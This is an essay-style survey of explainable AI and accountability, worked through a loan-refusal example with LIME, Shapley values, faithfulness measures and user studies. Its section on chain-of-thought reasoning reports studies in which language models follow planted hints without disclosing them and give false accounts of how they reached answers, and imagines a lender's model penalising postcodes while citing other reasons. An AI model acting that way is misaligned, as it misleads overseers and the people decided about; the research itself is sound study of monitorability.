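In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from them. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

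It is hard to measure how rare these cases are, because people who never learn the basis of a decision seldom discover that it was wrong. Applicants also cannot tell in advance whether theirs is one of the rare cases. Still, frequency matters to Vredenburgh's argument, because under her own test the interest must be widespread and the burden tolerable. A less burdensome rule might be to require a detailed explanation only when an applicant disputes the facts, along the lines of Doshi-Velez and colleagues' third condition.

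Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people they decide about a certain kind of consideration, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate this duty. They count this as a weighty reason against opaque systems. On this view, a lender could wrong an applicant by the way it reached a refusal even if the refusal was correct, so this argument for transparency does not depend on how many mistakes transparency catches.

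### Explaining and facing consequences

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, distinguish two parts of accountability in Bovens's sense, explaining one's conduct and facing consequences for it, and argue that a person may have to do one without the other. After an accident, more people usually have to explain themselves than face consequences. For instance, an employee may have to give evidence in court when only the employer owed the victim a legal duty.

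Different consequences also call for different explanations. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a system recommends insulin for a patient. An explanation could describe the recommendation, state that insulin lowered the patient's glucose, or say why insulin was the right choice, such as because simpler treatments had failed. XAI can help people describe how the model arrived at the recommendation, but those who built or used the system must explain why the recommendation was right.

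Those reasons matter a great deal for moral blame. Suppose engineers fit a car with automatic emergency braking, for reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject, and in a rare case it injures someone. Porter and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the engineers if they did the work diligently. But strict legal liability applies regardless of fault, so a defendant may have to pay compensation however good its reasons were.

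A lender could therefore send every refused applicant an accurate attribution and never correct a decision. Porter and colleagues warn that people may use the data XAI provides to avoid questions about whether they acted rightly. Vredenburgh makes the related point that an explanation cannot overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process, though such a process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

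### How explanations can misdirect blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post hoc explanations can make accountability worse. Blaming someone is partly a response to their reasons for acting, so if a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may blame the system and overlook its developers. People already blame AI systems that cause harm, and in one study they blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions. Lima and colleagues expect explanations to increase this blame by making systems seem more capable and intentional.

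They also worry that people will be blamed for the decisions made about them. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan may seem to have had control over the result. But the applicant did not choose the threshold of 25 points, and may have no way to earn another £15,000. Developers could exploit this appearance of control to escape responsibility.

The evidence for the two claims is uneven. Studies have found that people blame AI systems, but Lima and colleagues mostly infer that post hoc explanations would increase this blame or shift it to decision subjects. The risk also seems to depend on who gives the explanation. A message in the system's name, such as "I refused you because of your income", encourages the applicant to see the system as the decision-maker, whereas a letter in which the lender defends its 10-point rule makes it much clearer whom to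 blame. Lima and colleagues recommend interpretable models that emphasise developers' responsibilities, along with binding regulation.

### Testing, audits, records and strict liability

In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) lists explainability techniques as one of many mechanisms of accountability, alongside courts, auditors, whistleblowers and the press. Four alternatives are especially relevant to the loan. A lender can test its model on past cases, or an outsider can audit its decisions. The lender can keep a record of each decision, including the data used and where they came from. The law can also make the lender strictly liable for certain harms.

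| Alternative | What it offers that an explanation of the refusal does not | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often the score correctly predicts repayment | Which facts led to this refusal |
| Outside audit | Whether the lender refuses one group much more often than another | Whether missed payments or something else made the difference for this applicant |
| Decision record | Who reported the two missed payments, and when | How those payments turned into a refusal |
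| Strict liability | Compensation without proof of fault, though no new information | What went wrong and what the lender should change |

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses the testing approach for medicine under the name of reliabilism. In lending, tests are least informative about the people who are refused loans, because a lender normally finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. And a score that is right about 95 people in 100 is still wrong about five, who cannot tell from the test that the score is wrong about them.

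For an audit, Vredenburgh mentions a rule of thumb that US officials use in hiring. They look for discrimination if a protected group's success rate is 80% or less of the most successful group's. Suppose an auditor borrowed this test for the lender, which approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another:

42 ÷ 60 = 70%

A lender that refused one group more often than another would have to explain the gap, although no individual refusal would have revealed it. But the ratio between the refusal rates does not show what caused the gap. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as White ones. The White patients might really be sicker, or the hospital might be missing illness in Black patients. An auditor has to know more about how the hospital measures sickness to tell which is true. *Towards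 algorithm auditing* likewise presents explanations as necessary for people to contest decisions properly.

Porter and colleagues class audits and audit trails as ways of giving an explanation, which is a broad use of the term. The lender can use them to account for its conduct without explaining the model. A record that names the credit agency that reported the missed payments might be more useful to the refused applicant than any description of the network.

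Strict liability depends least on explanation, but a victim usually still has to connect the defendant to the harm. Suppose the law made lenders pay for losses when false data caused them to refuse a loan. An applicant refused over two recorded missed payments should have received the loan if both records were false. If only one was false, the lender would have refused anyway, so the false entry would have caused no loss. If the lender used an opaque network, a court could settle the question by ordering the lender to rerun it on the corrected record. Nobody would have to understand the network, but the court would still have a counterfactual explanation of the refusal.

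## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

A court that reruns a lender's network on a corrected record sees directly how the network responds. Most explanations, such as feature attributions, local surrogates and paragraphs written by a language model, are instead claims about the network, and they can be false even when they sound reasonable.

An explanation must be correct to serve either curiosity or accountability. Someone who studies networks for their own sake gains nothing from a false account of how one works. An ombudsman who receives a false account will question the lender about the wrong rule, and the lender may sincerely defend a rule that its network doesn't follow. Researchers can test an explanation against the network, as Wang and colleagues did with their circuit, but an applicant normally has to rely on what the lender says.

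### What LIME and Shapley values compute

LIME uses this formula to choose its simple stand-in for a complicated model:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, f is the complicated model, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, such as linear ones. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by the number of inputs it uses. "Argmin" picks the g with the smallest total, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x). In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

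L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over many variations z of the case x. Each z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of which words are present. D(x, z) is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly a variation loses weight as that distance grows.

Someone must choose G, D and σ before running LIME. The choice of D and σ hardly matters for the loan score, because the score is linear. A linear g that uses income and missed payments would have weights of 1 and −10 in any neighbourhood. But a network's output may curve so sharply that no simple model fits it, even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest telling users how well the simple model fits. They also point out that the simplified description of the input may omit what the model responds to. For example, a list of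 which image patches are present or absent cannot show that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used form of feature attribution. It relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

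φᵢ is the contribution of input i. F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in S and F, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). f(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that i makes.

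Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input contributes nothing. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

### Two correct reasons for the same refusal

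The refused applicant has an income of £30,000, two recorded missed payments and a score of 10. Suppose that applicants on average earn £40,000 and have 0.5 missed payments, and that the two are unrelated. Somebody who knew nothing about this applicant would expect a score of 40 − 5 = 35. Knowing only the income, they would expect 30 − 5 = 25, and knowing only the missed payments, 40 − 20 = 20. With two inputs, each bracket in Shapley's formula has a weight of ½:

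income: ½ × (25 − 35) + ½ × (10 − 20) = −10

missed payments: ½ × (20 − 35) + ½ × (10 − 25) = −15

For a linear score, an input's contribution can be calculated directly by multiplying its weight by its difference from a baseline, here the average applicant. The missed payments therefore contribute −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15, which makes them the main reason for the low score.

The lender could just as well compare the applicant with the people it approved. Suppose they earn £50,000 on average and have 0.2 missed payments:

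income: 1 × (30 − 50) = −20

missed payments: −10 × (2 − 0.2) = −18

Now income is the main reason. Both answers are arithmetically right, since 35 − 10 − 15 and 48 − 20 − 18 both come to 10. The simpler attribution of +30 and −20 uses a baseline of no income and no missed payments. The lender has explained the same score by comparing the applicant with two different groups. An applicant who hears about missed payments has a reason to check the credit record, while one who hears about income may just look for a better-paid job.

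US lenders face this choice when they refuse credit, because they must state their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the official interpretation of the rules gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those at or slightly above the pass mark. The last row of the table adds invented averages for such a borderline group.

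| Baseline | Average income | Average missed payments | Average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £40,000 | 0.5 | 35 | −10 | −15 |
| Approved applicants | £50,000 | 0.2 | 48 | −20 | −18 |
| Applicants who just passed | £32,000 | 0.6 | 26 | −2 | −14 |

Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the pass mark. They argue that a refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and should show the applicant where the application fell short. This is a good argument, but it depends on the purpose of the notice, so nobody could have settled the choice of baseline by studying the score more closely.

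Shapley values also have to divide effects that inputs produce only together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 when they occur together, but have no effect separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each input in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the predicted risk by 4, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

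### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered disagreement between explanations in their everyday work. The same researchers compared six attribution methods on four tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

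Even a single method can give different results each time it is run. Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for most models, so software estimates them from random samples. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that runs the estimate twice, with different random seeds, and gets two different sets of important inputs. More samples would reduce that kind of error, but they would not resolve differences between two methods that measure different things.

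Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the meaning of an "absent" input and which variations count as local. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting them would at least let an ombudsman see that the lender had compared the applicant with approved customers, and ask why.

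*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. That could spare a lender some conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since two methods that share a mistaken assumption can agree and both be wrong.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of feature attribution methods can fail to show how a model would respond to a small change in an input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. People often use the methods for this purpose.

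The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties, which are usually presented as advantages.

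Completeness can mislead even when a network uses only one input. Suppose a network scores applicants on income alone, giving this applicant 10 and applicants 20 on average. Completeness then requires the contribution of income to be 10 − 20 = −10, however the score varies with income. In one such network, the score might rise with every extra pound, while in another it might fall until income reached £35,000 and then rise steeply. Both would produce the same attribution, although a small pay rise would raise this applicant's score in the first network and lower it in the second.

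Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to networks with many inputs. Suppose the ombudsman uses an attribution to decide whether a little more income raises the score or lowers it. Call the ombudsman's worst-case chance of being right about a network that raises it the specificity, and the worst-case chance of being right about one that lowers it the sensitivity. For complete and linear methods,

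specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof requires that the baseline include cases some distance from the applicant, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than further away. Neural networks are generally flexible enough, but linear models are not, so the proof does not apply to the attributions for the loan score.

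The theorem concerns the worst possible network, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying inputs to which the output was sensitive. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

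Shapley values are still a valid way to divide the gap between one output and an average, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A lender could run its network with an income of £31,000, then £32,000, and so on, and report the outputs. These would be hard to dispute, but they would cover only the changes the lender tried, and an outsider would need access to the network to repeat the test.

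### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

If methods disagree, a natural response is to measure which explanation is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues show that the measures disagree too. They compare three:

- Infidelity takes the contributions as predictions of how much the output will change when someone alters the inputs, and averages the squared errors.
- Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation names as important and measures how far the output falls.
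- Comprehensiveness removes those inputs and measures how far the output falls.

A faithful explanation should have low infidelity. The model's output should also fall only a little when just the inputs named in the explanation remain, and a lot when those inputs are removed. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They scored three explanations, each naming two inputs as the most important.

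| Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input scores worst on the other two measures, because the inputs in this model interact. The first and second inputs have almost no effect without the other two inputs.

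Shanklin and colleagues built this model to make the measures conflict, so it doesn't show how often they conflict in practice. Their explanation of the conflict is persuasive, though. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but calling a set of inputs important is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. Researchers have to decide which meaning suits the use before they measure faithfulness. For example, someone checking whether a loan refusal was due to a false entry on the credit record needs the inputs whose correction would change the result. These may not be the inputs that would produce a refusal by themselves.

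A party with an interest in the outcome can choose or shape an explanation that favours it, as Martens and colleagues warn.

### Simplified models or interpretable ones

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare most XAI methods to scientific models that are useful but not quite true, such as Newtonian physics. Newtonian physics works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. Likewise, a local surrogate can help an expert predict what a network will do with similar cases and answer "what if" questions, provided the expert knows where the approximation holds.

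Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example from Miller. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If they learn it has three wings, they will probably conclude that it is a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, they may decide it is a fly. No single number for the importance of wings describes both responses, because the effect depends on the size of the change. It also depends on the other inputs, since the person would accept that the creature is a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings.

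They therefore think that a simplified model can mislead people who do not know its limits, and that XAI researchers had mostly avoided testing and documenting those limits. This is a serious problem for accountability because the applicant and the ombudsman are the people least likely to know where an approximation is inaccurate, and the lender that supplies it may not know either. Mittelstadt and colleagues want methods that let people question a system interactively and contest its decisions, rather than methods that give them a single approximation as the explanation.

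In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should avoid the approximation by building inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She says post hoc explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP to explain complicated models, agree that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

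A complicated model may be more accurate, so insisting on a simple one could cause more wrongful refusals. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and complain that most people never try to build an interpretable model. A lender could test this by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors. Rudin's demand looks reasonable when a model has few inputs and a person can understand each one. It is much harder to meet for language models, judging by the compute that Gao and colleagues' sparse networks require.

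Some questions about an explanation remain open even when the model is interpretable. The loan score is about as interpretable as a model can be, but the main reason for the refusal still depends on the baseline. An applicant who has the formula, though, can check any reason the lender offers and doesn't need the lender to pick a main one. With an opaque network, the applicant depends on the lender's choice of both method and baseline.

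### Language models' written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about the technique, and estimated that 21.7% of them depend on reading it as one. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

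A model's written explanation can be wrong about quite simple things. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues require written reasoning to identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but they do not expect it to mention every internal step.

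Researchers can partly test whether a model's explanation is correct without looking inside the model, by planting a hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and an answer described as obtained without authorisation. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers cannot take length as a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

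These percentages depend heavily on the test, so no single number should be quoted as the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young put the figure for DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, and suggests that the difference from Anthropic's 39% is due to more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying Young's transcripts gave 94.8%.

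Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to the main classifier, individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their cases, and this rate was not strongly related to model size. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about what they had supposedly answered before (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one described as coming from unauthorised access (79.4%).

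Young also used a rougher keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An applicant who received only the final answer would therefore miss most mentions of the hint, even if the lender could find them in the full text.

Planted hints are artificial, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with a different argument each time. Hint tests can also miss problems, because a model may mention the hint and misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

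The newest follow-up, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could already answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer outright, while complex hints gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to work out to find the suggested answer.

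All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without disclosing it and subtracted the share on which it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, undisclosed following fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always disclosed it.

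A likely reason is that a model has to write down a calculation it cannot do in one step. But Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models ignored complex hints because they failed to work them out or because they were less willing to follow them after reasoning openly. Models also tended to disclose hints they could have worked out silently. This is encouraging, but it means the disclosure may be a habit that further training could remove.

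The result for simple hints is more worrying for a lender that uses a language model to assess applications. The model doesn't need a long calculation to mark an applicant down for their postcode, so it could do this and then write an explanation that blames missed payments instead.

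## What different audiences need and what experiments with them show

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless to the person who receives it. For example, a list of every weight in a lender's neural network would not help an applicant who was refused a loan.

### Six roles in one refusal

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom. They distinguish six roles, using a loan application as one example. Creators build or own the system. Operators, such as the lender's staff who deal with customers, give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions informed by those outputs. In the loan example, they are the senior staff who set the rules for turning an output into a decision, and the applicant is the decision subject. Data subjects are the people whose records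 trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

The table applies these roles to the refused loan, supposing that the lender uses a network trained on earlier borrowers.

| Role | Who has it | What they must be able to do | What information that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The developers | Find faults and repair them | The network's internals and its behaviour on many applications |
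| Operator | The loan officer | Enter the right data and answer the applicant's questions | The data used and the main causes of this refusal |
| Executor | Senior staff | Decide how far to rely on the network | How often it is wrong, and about whom |
| Decision subject | The applicant | Improve a later application or dispute this one | The entries on the credit record and their effect on the result |
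| Data subject | Earlier borrowers | Decide whether to ask the lender to delete their data | Which data the lender used and what deletion would change |
| Examiner | The ombudsman or regulator | Check the lender's account of its conduct | A record of the decision, a way to rerun the network, and the lender's reasons |

Distinguishing operators from executors is useful for accountability. The loan officer who writes to the applicant did not choose the pass mark and may not know how to defend it, so an ombudsman who wants a justification has to question senior staff. One person can also have several roles. Someone who follows a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision subject, and can ignore a bad route.

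Examiners also need access to the system as it was when it made the decision, which other audiences can mostly do without. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an investigator may want to try new inputs and see how the system would have responded at that time. If the lender has retrained its network since the refusal, the ombudsman could end up investigating a different model.

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) instead groups people by motive. Developers want to test and improve their applications, and theorists want to understand neural networks and advance the theory of AI. Bau's curiosity would put him among the theorists. Ethicists, including lawyers, journalists and policymakers, want assurance of fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding what to do with an output or justifying what they did. Preece and colleagues observe that users,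 unlike the other three groups, generally do not contribute to the literature on explanation.

Preece and colleagues define the user community very broadly. For an insurance company, it includes the employee who operates the AI tool, the company's director and the clients. By the same reasoning, a lender's director and a refused applicant would be in one group, although one may be accountable to the other. Preece and colleagues partly recognise this in a footnote, where they suggest that decision subjects may belong with the ethicists if they feel less empowered.

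Orgad and colleagues match five audiences with actions they might take and outputs they would need. Developers might remove a behaviour, so they need methods for modifying it. Deployment engineers need explanations of errors in a particular application, and domain experts need explanations in terms of their own field. End users need a high-level rationale so that they can trust or override an output. Policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system. The table has no row for decision subjects, the people about whom decisions are made. A summary of the whole system is more useful to a regulator checking thousands of loans than to an ombudsman with a single complaint.

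### Brevity, secrecy and who decides

An explanation that helps one audience can hinder another. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important inputs but only needed to hear that another $200 of income would secure the loan. An investigator might want all 100, in case a postcode is among them. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of experiments, reports that giving users several types of explanation at once increased their mental effort and slowed them down.

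Disclosure can also conflict with trade secrecy. Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation may reveal a bank's income threshold. With the simple loan score, two refusal letters could reveal everything. Suppose the applicant, who has two missed payments, learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and a friend with one missed payment learns the same about £35,000. If they guess that each missed payment costs the same, they can work out the rest:

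cost of one missed payment = 45 − 35 = 10 points

pass mark = 35 − 10 = 25 points

Tomsett and colleagues mention that a lender may fear applicants will game a system they understand. This fear is not very convincing for the loan score, because the honest ways to raise that score are to earn more and pay bills on time, which the lender presumably wants. The fear is more reasonable if a model relies on something applicants can change without becoming more likely to repay.

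One solution is to give each role different access. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could keep its internal workings from outsiders, and withhold explanations based on similar cases from people who should not see other borrowers' data. That may be fair to an applicant who still gets a usable reason. It would serve the ombudsman poorly, because the lender would choose what the person investigating it could see. Giving the ombudsman confidential access would protect the lender's secrets without letting the lender make that choice.

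### Three levels of evaluation

In the 2017 paper where they defined interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe three ways to test the quality of an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it, such as doctors making diagnoses. As a baseline, they recommend explanations that people write to help one another with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. Participants might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or choose the better of two explanations. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants, and researchers instead measure a stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses.

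Researchers could run an application-grounded test of the loan score by giving half of an ombudsman's staff an attribution with each disputed refusal and counting how many false credit entries each half found. In a human-grounded test, volunteers would use the formula to predict scores. A functionally-grounded test might just record that the formula has two inputs. The loan score would do very well on the last two tests, but those results would not show how it would do on the first. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model.

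Researchers seldom run such experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Suh and colleagues read those and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people:

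128 ÷ 18,254 = 0.7%

The true share is probably higher. The search terms left out the common phrase "user study", and the search missed papers that mention their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated its method with users. On either figure, most papers offer no evidence that their explanations help anyone. Some of the tests Suh and colleagues found were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

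### Whether a clear model helps people notice mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All four versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

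People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely to follow the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, though they would have done better to follow them exactly. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

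That second effect was small. Judging by the published test statistics, seeing the formula accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers for the three-bathroom apartment, while the advantage of the two-input formula accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in how well they guessed the model's predictions. But the effect appeared again when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. It is also the opposite of what most people would expect.

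The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the clear and opaque models essentially disappeared. An ombudsman with the loan formula could make a similar mistake by checking the sum carefully but never asking whether the applicant missed the two payments. The people who best predicted the model were also not the best at catching its error, which shows why a human-grounded test can mislead.

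### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons.

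Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the most influential words. About 100 people completed each version. The results for beer reviews were typical:

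| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their performance further. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so people became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

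Later research has mostly supported this result. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small gain from explanations may be an overestimate.

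Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases. Even for one type, results can differ between experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment in which similar cases made people more accurate when the AI was right. In another, on stock trading, similar cases made people more likely to follow a confident AI that was wrong. Both results would be expected if the similar cases simply persuaded people.

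### Whether people read explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that participants would read the explanations they were given. They asked participants to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then predicted again. Some got no explanation, and the rest got the same kind of feature attribution, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covers 283 people.

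Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not comply. They concede that they hid it too well. The AI also agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so people had little reason to keep reading. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them.

When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience did somewhat better with text, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of cases. Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis before collecting the data or test the differences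 between these smaller groups, so the exact percentages deserve caution. Still, a refused applicant is most likely to receive a paragraph of text, and few applicants will know much about AI.

### Experiments with clinicians

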